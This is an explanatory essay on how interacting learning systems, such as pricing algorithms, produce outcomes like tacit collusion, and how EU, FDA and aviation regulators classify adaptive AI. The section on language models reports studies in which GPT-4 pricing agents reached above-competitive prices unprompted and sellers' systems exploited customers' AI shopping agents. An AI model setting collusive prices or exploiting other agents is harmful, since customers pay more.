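Some inputs that designers fail to foresee come from other programs. For example, two competing shops may each use pricing software that takes the other shop's price as input, so each program is part of the other's environment.

### Two learners as one fixed rule

The state-space argument extends easily to such a pair. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the enlarged states of two programs, $F_1$ and $F_2$ their update rules, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their output rules. If each program's input is the other's latest output, then

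$z_1' = F_1(z_1,\ g_2(z_2)), \qquad z_2' = F_2(z_2,\ g_1(z_1))$

The right-hand sides depend only on $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the *joint state* $(z_1, z_2)$ has its own update rule, which never changes, even if both programs are learning. Customers' purchases are an outside input to this rule. The construction works for any number of programs.

We can write down the joint rule only if we know both programs. From $F_1$ alone we can work out how the first program would respond to any series of prices, but not which series it will receive, because that depends on how the second program responds to the first. The pair can therefore behave in ways that neither program does when we test it against a fixed list of prices.

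### Two booksellers

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking more than a million dollars each for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. According to his explanation, quoted in The Register (2011), a seller called profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

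One round therefore multiplied the price by

$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$

which is a rise of about 27 per cent a day. An excerpt from Eisen's own post, reprinted as *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*, gives the cheaper new copy's price when his laboratory first looked, while used copies started at $35.54. Bordeebook's rule turns that price into about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds turn this into $23.7 million. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. From an ordinary price of $40, the same two rules would take about eight weeks to get there.

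Neither rule learned anything. If bordeebook's price had stayed at $40, profnath would have charged $39.93 every day, and if profnath's price had stayed at $40, bordeebook would have charged $50.82. Prices kept rising because each seller reacted to the other and the product of their two factors, which appears in neither rule, was greater than 1. If bordeebook's factor had been 1.001 instead of 1.270589, both prices would have slowly fallen. A maximum price in either program would have stopped both prices from rising indefinitely.

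### A market with two prices

A price of $23.7 million is harmless because nobody pays it. Economists are more concerned about programs that keep prices moderately high, since customers do pay those prices.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $2, and each charges either $7 or $8. One customer a day buys from the cheaper shop, and the shops share the sale equally if their prices match. The table gives one shop's daily profit.

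| | Rival charges 7 | Rival charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 7 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Charge 8 | 0 | 3.00 |

Each seller earns more by charging $7 than $8, whatever its rival charges. The only Nash equilibrium, a combination in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, is therefore for both to charge $7. Both would earn more if they both charged $8.

Shops that meet every day can keep the higher price if undercutting has consequences. Suppose both follow the rule "charge $8 if we charged the same price yesterday, and $3 otherwise". A shop that undercuts earns $5 today but only 50 cents tomorrow, when both charge $3. Over the two days it makes $5.50 instead of $6. Following this rule requires remembering yesterday's prices, but not learning. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that rest on such rewards and punishments, since sellers can also charge high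 prices by mistake.

### Q-learning programs that punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn to collude by trial and error. It placed two Q-learning programs in a simulated market with 15 possible prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

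Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each price, given the two prices in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each sale, the program corrected the entry it had just used:

$Q' = (1 - \alpha)\,Q + \alpha\,(\pi + 0.95\,M)$

Here $\pi$ is the profit, $M$ is the highest estimate available in the next period, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is exponential smoothing again, but with a target that depends on the program's other estimates. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their tables. A run ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

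Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent for the competitive level to 100 per cent for the monopoly level. When two programs competed in the main experiment, they reached 85 per cent on average. The figure fell to 64 per cent with three programs and 56 per cent with four.

Further tests showed that the programs found these strategies by learning, but that memory and reaction to the rival kept prices high afterwards. Without a memory of past prices, the programs made only modest gains. When the weight on future profits fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell to 16 per cent. The researchers also forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had ended. In one example, the starting price was 1.78 and the other program responded with a price of about 1.54. In most cases, both programs returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The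 cut left the first program worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases.

Each program's strategy was hard to make sense of on its own. Strategies varied so much between runs that their average was almost flat, so Calvano and colleagues suggest studying them in pairs. Once learning has ended, the two programs' most recent prices make up the whole joint state. The joint rule can then be drawn as 225 points, one for each pair of prices, with an arrow from each point to the one that follows it. In 92 per cent of runs, every point eventually led back to the pair's usual prices.

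When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the average gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

The experiment has important limits. At typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. But profits started to rise much earlier, and a firm might train its program in a simulation first. Both programs were also of the same type, and the market was much simpler than a real one.

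### What a program learns from each sale

Pricing programs can also reach high prices without memory or punishment. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) studied programs that had no memory of past prices and whose only objective was the current period's profit, so the threat of later punishment could not affect their choices. The product cost 2, the monopoly price was 10, and the programs could choose among 100 prices.

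The researchers compared two ways of learning. In asynchronous learning, a program revises its estimate only for the price it charged. In synchronous learning, it also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and revises all its estimates. Over 100 runs, the asynchronous programs settled at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06. The synchronous programs settled every time at 2.13, a Nash equilibrium price, and took about 105 periods instead of 4,600.

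In the market with two prices, suppose both shops' programs estimate that $8 earns 3.00 and $7 earns 2.50, because they have always happened to charge the same price as each other. Both now charge $8 and earn 3.00, which confirms the estimate. An asynchronous program never revises its estimate for $7, so it never learns that undercutting would earn 5.00.

A synchronous program calculates this figure after the first day. If it moves its estimate for $7 a tenth of the way there each day, the estimate rises from 2.50 to 2.75, 2.98 and 3.18. After three days, both programs switch to $7, and they stay at that price because they now calculate that $8 would have earned nothing.

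Here the high price comes from what the programs fail to learn. Occasional random prices helped only a little in the experiments. It worked much better to build in the knowledge that customers buy less at higher prices, which let the programs correct some of their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. With five firms and no weight on future profits, even asynchronous programs showed little tendency to settle on prices above competitive levels.

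Asker and colleagues also ran programs that remembered past prices and cared about future profits. Prices could then exceed competitive levels even with synchronous learning, though by less than with asynchronous learning. A comparison with programs without memory showed that much of the increase did not depend on punishment. This qualifies Calvano and colleagues' explanation based on punishment, although their forced price cuts are good evidence that their own programs had learned to punish. The two mechanisms can operate together. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues started the programs with very high estimates and no random exploration, much as Asker and colleagues did, and the programs colluded almost perfectly.

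### Programs that ignore each other

Prices can also rise when the programs ignore their rivals. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied two sellers that each set prices with an upper-confidence-bound algorithm like UCB1. Each program observed only its own profits and modeled them as depending only on its own price and chance.

We can follow the mechanism in the two-price market if we divide the profits by 5, which puts them in the 0-to-1 range that UCB1 requires. Suppose the shops happen to try the two prices in opposite order.

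| Day | First shop | Second shop | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | high | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | high | low | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | low | low | 0.5 each |
| 4 | low | low | 0.5 each |
| 5 | high | high | 0.6 each |

After the second day, both programs have recorded one profit of 1 at the low price and one of 0 at the high price. Since they have the same record and follow the same rule, they charge the same price on every later day. Each then earns 0.5 at the low price and 0.6 at the high price. Its rule treats the difference as the effect of its own price, although both prices changed. Hansen and colleagues proved that when profits have no random element, the share of days on which such programs charge the low price shrinks towards zero.

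Chance breaks this link by giving the two programs different records, so they start to experiment at different times. Hansen and colleagues simulated this with 91 prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. They ran each setting 500 times for two million periods. When chance variation was ten times as large as the highest possible profit signal, the median price was 0.47, and the two prices ended within a cent of each other in 3 per cent of runs. When it was a tenth as large, the median price was 0.75, and the two prices ended within a cent of each other in 69 per cent of runs.

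The result therefore depended on the programs' experiments being correlated. Programs that instead chose a random price 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise the price with the best average, stayed close to the competitive price at every noise level.

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in Amazon prices for 830 products. Where demand seemed to vary least, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the mechanism, but the researchers did not know which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were, and they don't claim that the mechanism caused the pattern.

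Later results differ on how common the effect is likely to be. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that a small difference between two UCB programs, or some randomness in how they break ties, may not be enough to prevent lasting high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* found that most of the common bandit algorithms reached equilibrium prices in simulations. Prices stayed higher only when all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB or Q-learning, and the effect weakened with more sellers. The two results are compatible, since slightly different versions of the same algorithm may still keep prices high even if different kinds of algorithms do not. How much the effect matters in practice then depends on how many competing sellers use the same software, which outsiders rarely know.

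### Fast and slow sellers

In the next case, the rules are fixed and the sellers differ in how quickly they can change prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected frequent price data for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday mornings. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more for the same products, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more.

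A calculation with the demand formula that Hansen and colleagues used shows how speed alone can raise prices. Each seller's costs are zero, and its sales are $0.48 - 0.9p + 0.6q$, where $p$ is its own price and $q$ is its rival's. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 0.40. Now suppose one seller can respond at once, by a fixed rule that always gives its most profitable reply:

$p_{\text{fast}} = 0.267 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,p_{\text{slow}}$

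The slow seller's manager knows that the fast seller will follow any price cut, and that a cut therefore wins fewer customers than before. The slow seller's best price is now 0.457, and the fast seller responds with 0.419. Both prices are above 0.40 and both sellers earn more, but the fast seller charges the lower price and makes the higher profit. If the fast seller's program matched the slow seller's price, the slow seller would do best to charge 0.80, the monopoly price.

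Brown and MacKay show that when all firms can respond automatically, simple linear rules can support even fully collusive prices in equilibrium, without a punishment scheme. They note that the booksellers' spiral, which also came from linear rules, was not an equilibrium. In their model of the five retailers, pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent compared with simultaneous price setting. These estimates depend on the model, because nobody observed the same retailers without their software.

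Several of these mechanisms appear together in the evidence from petrol stations. Asker and colleagues cite a study of German stations by Assad and colleagues (2020), in which margins rose by up to 38 per cent when stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. According to Brown and MacKay, in markets with two stations, margins rose only where both had adopted the technology. They think either collusion or automatic responses could explain this.

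### Language models

Language models can reach high prices without long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, an agent received recent market results along with plans and observations it had written for itself earlier. The model's weights were frozen, so these texts were the part of the state that changed.

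The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although nobody had told them to collude. Prices were substantially higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Some of the agents' notes included concerns about price wars. These notes are imperfect evidence of why the agents set the prices they did, since a language model's stated reasons don't always match what determines its output, but the notes were also inputs to later decisions.

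*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. The outcome depended on this memory, which was stored as text, and on whatever the model had learned about business before the experiment. The paper also reports work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited weaknesses in customers' AI shopping agents. The platforms and sellers were not competitors, but customers were still worse off.

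### Regret matching and chaotic learning

Theorists have proved some guarantees about how learners behave together. In 2000 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published an adaptive rule called *regret matching*. Suppose a shop charged $8 yesterday. It works out how much more it would have earned on average if it had charged $7 every time it charged $8. If the difference is positive, that amount is its regret, and the shop switches to $7 with a probability proportional to the regret. Otherwise it charges $8 again.

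Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players follow this rule, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. A *correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of joint choices in which no player gains by departing from their own part. A traffic light produces such a pattern, because a driver with a green light does best to go if the others stop at red. In the market with two prices, the only correlated equilibrium is for both shops to charge $7. If both have charged $8 for ten days, each has a regret of $2 a day and will eventually switch to $7.

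Like synchronous learning, the rule requires a shop to know what the other price would have earned. The guarantee covers only long-run frequencies. Many games have a large set of correlated equilibria, and play may keep moving among them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed that a broad class of rules in which players ignore each other's payoffs can't guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Asker and colleagues mention this result as a reason not to be surprised when pricing programs fail to reach a Nash equilibrium.

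Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game*, studied how play changes along the way. Their two learners play rock-paper-scissors, and each gradually chooses an action more often if it does better than the learner's own average:

$\dfrac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$

Here $x_i$ is the probability of action $i$, $u_i$ is its expected payoff against the opponent's current probabilities, and $\bar{u}$ is the learner's average payoff. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, and −1 for a loss, and the opponent plays rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The expected payoff is then 0.25 for paper, 0 for rock, and −0.25 for scissors, so the learner plays paper more often.

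If the opponent never changed, the learner would end up playing paper almost every time. But an opponent that also learns will respond with more scissors, which makes rock a good choice again. When ties score zero for both players, their probabilities of choosing each move rise and fall in regular patterns. When a tie gives one player a small reward at the other's expense, some starting points lead to chaos, where two runs that begin with almost the same probabilities soon become very different.

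The joint state in this model is only four numbers, and its update rule is fixed, short and deterministic. Neither learner behaves chaotically against a constant opponent, so the chaos arises because both adapt. The model is idealised, since real players see individual moves rather than probabilities. Even so, it shows that knowing the joint rule completely may not be enough to make a long forecast. Long-run averages are easier to predict. In this game each action's frequency still approaches one third, so a guarantee about frequencies can hold even when the path is unpredictable.

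### Whether co-adaptation is a new source of risk

Interaction between systems can create risk even when none of them learns, and this risk is not new. The booksellers' prices exploded under two fixed multiplications, and the fast seller raises prices with a formula that never changes. People who warn about *co-adaptation*, in which several systems learn from one another's behaviour, often treat it as a new source of risk, but anyone who looked only for learning would miss both of these cases.

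The number of reachable policies predicts the outcomes no better. Each bookseller's program could follow only one mapping from the rival's price to its own. The programs that Hansen and colleagues simulated could settle on any of 91 prices, and a Q-learning table with 15 prices and 225 states can hold about $10^{264}$ policies. Prices rose in all three cases, and they rose most in the booksellers' case.

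The effect of a wider search depends on what the programs can learn from it. Synchronous programs, which evaluate all 100 prices every period, end up at competitive prices, unlike asynchronous programs, which evaluate only one. But in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, more exploration tended to increase profits, because it gave the programs more chances to learn how their rival reacted.

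Learning adds to the risk by making harmful interactions harder to predict from the code. Someone who reads the booksellers' two rules before deployment can multiply the factors and predict the price spiral. Two Q-learning programs, however, learn to punish price cuts by interacting with each other, so the punishment isn't in their code, and it varies from run to run. After training, an inspector can work out what follows a price cut, but only by reading both programs' tables together.

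This supports the narrower claim that co-adaptation can produce harmful reactions that nobody programmed and that are specific to a particular group of systems. It can also have the opposite effect, as when two synchronous learners drive each other's prices down to cost.

Such systems are hard to test because their behavior depends on the particular group they are in. A record of old prices can't react, so it won't show how a program responds to retaliation. A live test with another program is better, but the result depends on the partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave programs that had long colluded new partners, a short test just after the change would have made them look almost competitive.

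## Where laws and regulators draw the line

A regulator usually has to classify a program in isolation, before anyone knows which other programs it will interact with. Some official texts classify a system by whether it changes after release. Others consider how its maker built it, whether it can infer, or whether the maker can specify future changes in advance. The state-space argument undermines some of these criteria more than others.

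### Optional adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1). Under that definition, an AI system runs on a machine, has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had this wording in August 2026.

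The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, confirm that learning in use is "not a decisive condition". An image classifier with frozen weights can therefore be an AI system. People can apply the definition without deciding whether learning changes a system's rule or only its state, so the state-space argument does not undermine it.

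Adaptiveness would be a hard test to apply if the Act required it. The guidelines describe it as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same inputs may produce different results. But a thermostat with a half-degree margin can also respond differently to the same reading without learning anything.

### Inference and human-written rules

Under the EU AI Act, a system must be able to infer to count as AI. The European Commission uses the word "infer" broadly, to include deriving a model from data while the system is being built. It accepts both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions from rules that doctors had supplied. The Act is not meant to cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

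This exclusion makes sense only if "rules" means the mapping from inputs to outputs that a system ends up with. Somebody wrote the conditions of a database search, but nobody wrote the mapping that a trained spam filter uses. If "rules" meant update rules, the exclusion would cover nearly everything, because people wrote the formula for gradient descent and a computer executes it automatically.

Even this reading doesn't fully explain the line, because people also wrote the rules in the expert systems. The guidelines include those systems because the program combines the rules to reach conclusions that nobody entered. In practice, then, the line depends partly on how people built the system and partly on what it can infer.

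### What the guidelines exclude

The guidelines describe four groups of systems that can infer only narrowly, if at all, and fall outside the definition.

- *Basic data processing* follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are ordinary spreadsheets and a dashboard that shows sales trends without recommending anything.
- *Classical heuristics* find approximate solutions by predefined rules based on experience. The example is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a formula, without learning from data.
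- *Simple prediction* covers any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
- *Mathematical optimisation* covers programs that speed up or approximate established methods. The guidelines put linear and logistic regression here, and treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing.

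Their general reason is that such systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This fits badly with the word "may". A frozen image classifier doesn't adjust itself in use either, yet they classify it differently. Long use is also a weak reason, since engineers have used backpropagation for decades.

How widely a chess program searches has little bearing on whether the guidelines cover it. A chess engine may compare millions of positions before it moves, and the guidelines list search among the knowledge-based AI techniques, but they exclude this engine because it didn't learn from data. They do cover the neural network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish, although it doesn't search through continuations.

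### Applying the guidelines to three algorithms

The guidelines don't mention exponential smoothing, Kalman filters or bandit algorithms, so their status has to come from the closest passages.

| Algorithm | Reasons to place it outside | Reasons to place it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Forecasts a shop's sales from an average | Adjusts to data during use |
| Kalman filter | Decades of use; the engineer writes the model | Infers a hidden quantity from encoded knowledge |
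| UCB1 | Simple statistics; trial and error | Learns from rewards |

The bakery's smoother is the easiest case, and it almost certainly falls outside the definition of an AI system. One of the excluded examples is a program that predicts how many items a shop will sell each day from an average, and the smoother differs only in weighting recent days more heavily. The definition would then exclude a program that learns from every day's sales, even though it covers a classifier that learns nothing after release.

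The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance, so it applies equally to the smoother and to a one-weight neural network that makes the same forecasts, which seems right. But suppose a company trains a large neural network to forecast patients' recovery times, and it is no more accurate than the historical average. Read literally, the exclusion covers this network too, so the Act would not apply to it because it performs badly.

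The standard Kalman filter probably falls outside as well, because its engineer supplies the whole model. The status of an adaptive filter is less clear, because it derives part of its model from data. The guidelines exclude some self-adjusting systems because their adjustments improve computational performance, but an adaptive filter's adjustments change its estimates.

A website that uses UCB1 to choose headlines is the hardest of the three to classify. It learns by trial and error from the rewards its choices bring, which is how the guidelines describe reinforcement learning, and they list personalised recommendations as one use of that method. But they also mention trial and error when describing classical heuristics, and UCB1 stores only counts. The description of reinforcement learning fits more closely, so the website's system probably falls within the definition. The European Commission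 warns against applying the definition mechanically, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

Meeting the definition has few consequences for most systems, because the main obligations depend on use. A bandit algorithm that chooses headlines and one that selects job applicants could share their code, but recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on this high-risk category on 19 May 2026. The Commission had promised to update its guidelines on the definition as necessary, but does not appear to have revised them in 2026.

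### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stated in April 2019 that the AI devices it had authorised so far generally used "locked" algorithms, which don't continually adapt or learn with each use. *FDA's AI White Paper*, the law firm Akin Gump's summary of a discussion paper from the same month, defines a locked algorithm as one that returns the same result each time it receives the same input, and an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour by "a defined learning process".

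That last phrase already describes learning as the state-space argument does, since a defined learning process is a fixed rule for changing the state. So the distinction has to be whether results can change during use, which depends on what counts as an input.

Suppose a heart monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's pulse is more than 30 beats a minute above its usual rate, which the monitor estimates by exponential smoothing. A pulse of 100 sets off the alarm if the estimate is 65, but not if it is 75. If only the latest pulse counts as the input, the monitor is adaptive, because the same input can give different results. If the patient's whole pulse record counts as the input, the monitor is locked, because the same record always gives the same result.

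FDA slides in FDLI's *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) place algorithms on a spectrum, from locked algorithms that people update occasionally to algorithms that a computer updates often. This suits products that receive regular new versions, but it combines who or what makes the updates with how often they happen, and these can vary independently. For example, a computer could retrain a device once a year without anyone checking the result, while engineers could approve a new version every day.

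A device can also get worse without changing. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, lists the risk that a device's patients come to differ from the people in its training data. A locked algorithm would still give the same result for the same scan, but more of its results may be wrong, and a criterion based on whether the algorithm changes after release does not cover this risk.

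### Changes the maker specifies beforehand

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law provides an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application.

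The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each change must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept this structure.

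The guidance covers both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". A device at either end of the 2019 spectrum can therefore have a plan. In practice, the FDA relies less on whether an algorithm is locked than on whether its maker can say in advance what will change and how to check the changes.

This requires the designer to foresee only a bound on later changes. The maker of the heart monitor might plan to retune the smoothing weight between 0.05 and 0.2, and to release a new value only if the monitor still detects 95 per cent of dangerous episodes in independent test data. The maker doesn't need to know in advance which value it will choose. A weight of 0.3 would fall outside the plan, and so would an untested weight of 0.1. The FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and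 "misbranded", and federal law prohibits shipping such a device between states.

The state-space argument does not undermine this criterion, because two devices can both follow fixed update rules even if only one maker can describe the changes those rules will produce. The FDA asks makers to describe both the specific modifications and the test that new versions must pass. A medical version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, would fit the criterion poorly because its maker could describe the test but not the modifications.

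Devices that contain somebody else's model pose a more common problem. IMDRF lists the risk that a device performs worse because an outside supplier has changed its general-purpose model. The device's maker may have planned all its own changes but be unable to say what the supplier will change. Counting the supplier as part of the system would not help the maker write the plan.

The EU has a similar provision in Article 43 of the AI Act as passed in 2024. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. Learning in use has no effect on whether something is an AI system, but it can affect whether a high-risk system needs a new assessment.

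### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a different criterion, AI's relationship to the human user. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels, from information tools with no link to decisions up to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The paper has no separate category for systems that learn in operation, although EASA tells authorities to ask how operators will detect declining performance after release. A flight controller that adjusts its own gains, as the X-15's did, could therefore rank the same as one with fixed gains if the pilot had the same role.

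EASA's early guidance seems to have avoided the problem. Slides that NASA presented in 2021 describe the guidance's target as "supervised, off-line learning", in which training takes place before the system enters service. In June, EASA (2026) proposed guidance that also covers reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner can stop training before its first flight or continue in the air, so the term doesn't specify whether training ends before the system enters service.

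### A language model with a stored memory

A language model with frozen weights can still learn from its context, and a program can save what the model learns as text. Suppose a hospital's assistant works this way, keeping notes between sessions. In March a doctor tells it to flag potassium levels above 5.0 instead of 5.5. In April it flags a result of 5.2, which it would have passed in February.

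| Criterion | How it classifies the assistant |
|---|---|
| Construction and inference (AI Act) | An AI system, with or without the notes |
| Same result for the same input (FDA, 2019) | Adaptive if the input is the test result; locked if the input includes the notes |
| Parameters that change with patient data (ISO) | Not continuously learning |
| Changes specified beforehand (FDA plans) | Depends on whether a new note modifies the device |

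The third row comes from a medical device specification by ISO, the international standards organisation. It describes continuous learning as a model modifying its parameters in response to patient data. The assistant's parameters, in the usual sense, are its weights, which never change. If an engineer stored the threshold as a number in the model and let software adjust it from patients' results, the device would be continuously learning, even if it behaved identically.

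If the notes count as an input, the assistant is still "locked", but a hospital then learns very little from that label. The manufacturer can't have tested the assistant with the doctor's note before release, and the note will affect every later potassium result until somebody deletes it.

A change control plan could cover the notes if the FDA treated them as modifications. The manufacturer might let the notes set only certain thresholds, each within a tested range, and have the software reject anything else. If doctors can save any instruction, the manufacturer can't list the possible changes in advance, even though the weights stay frozen.
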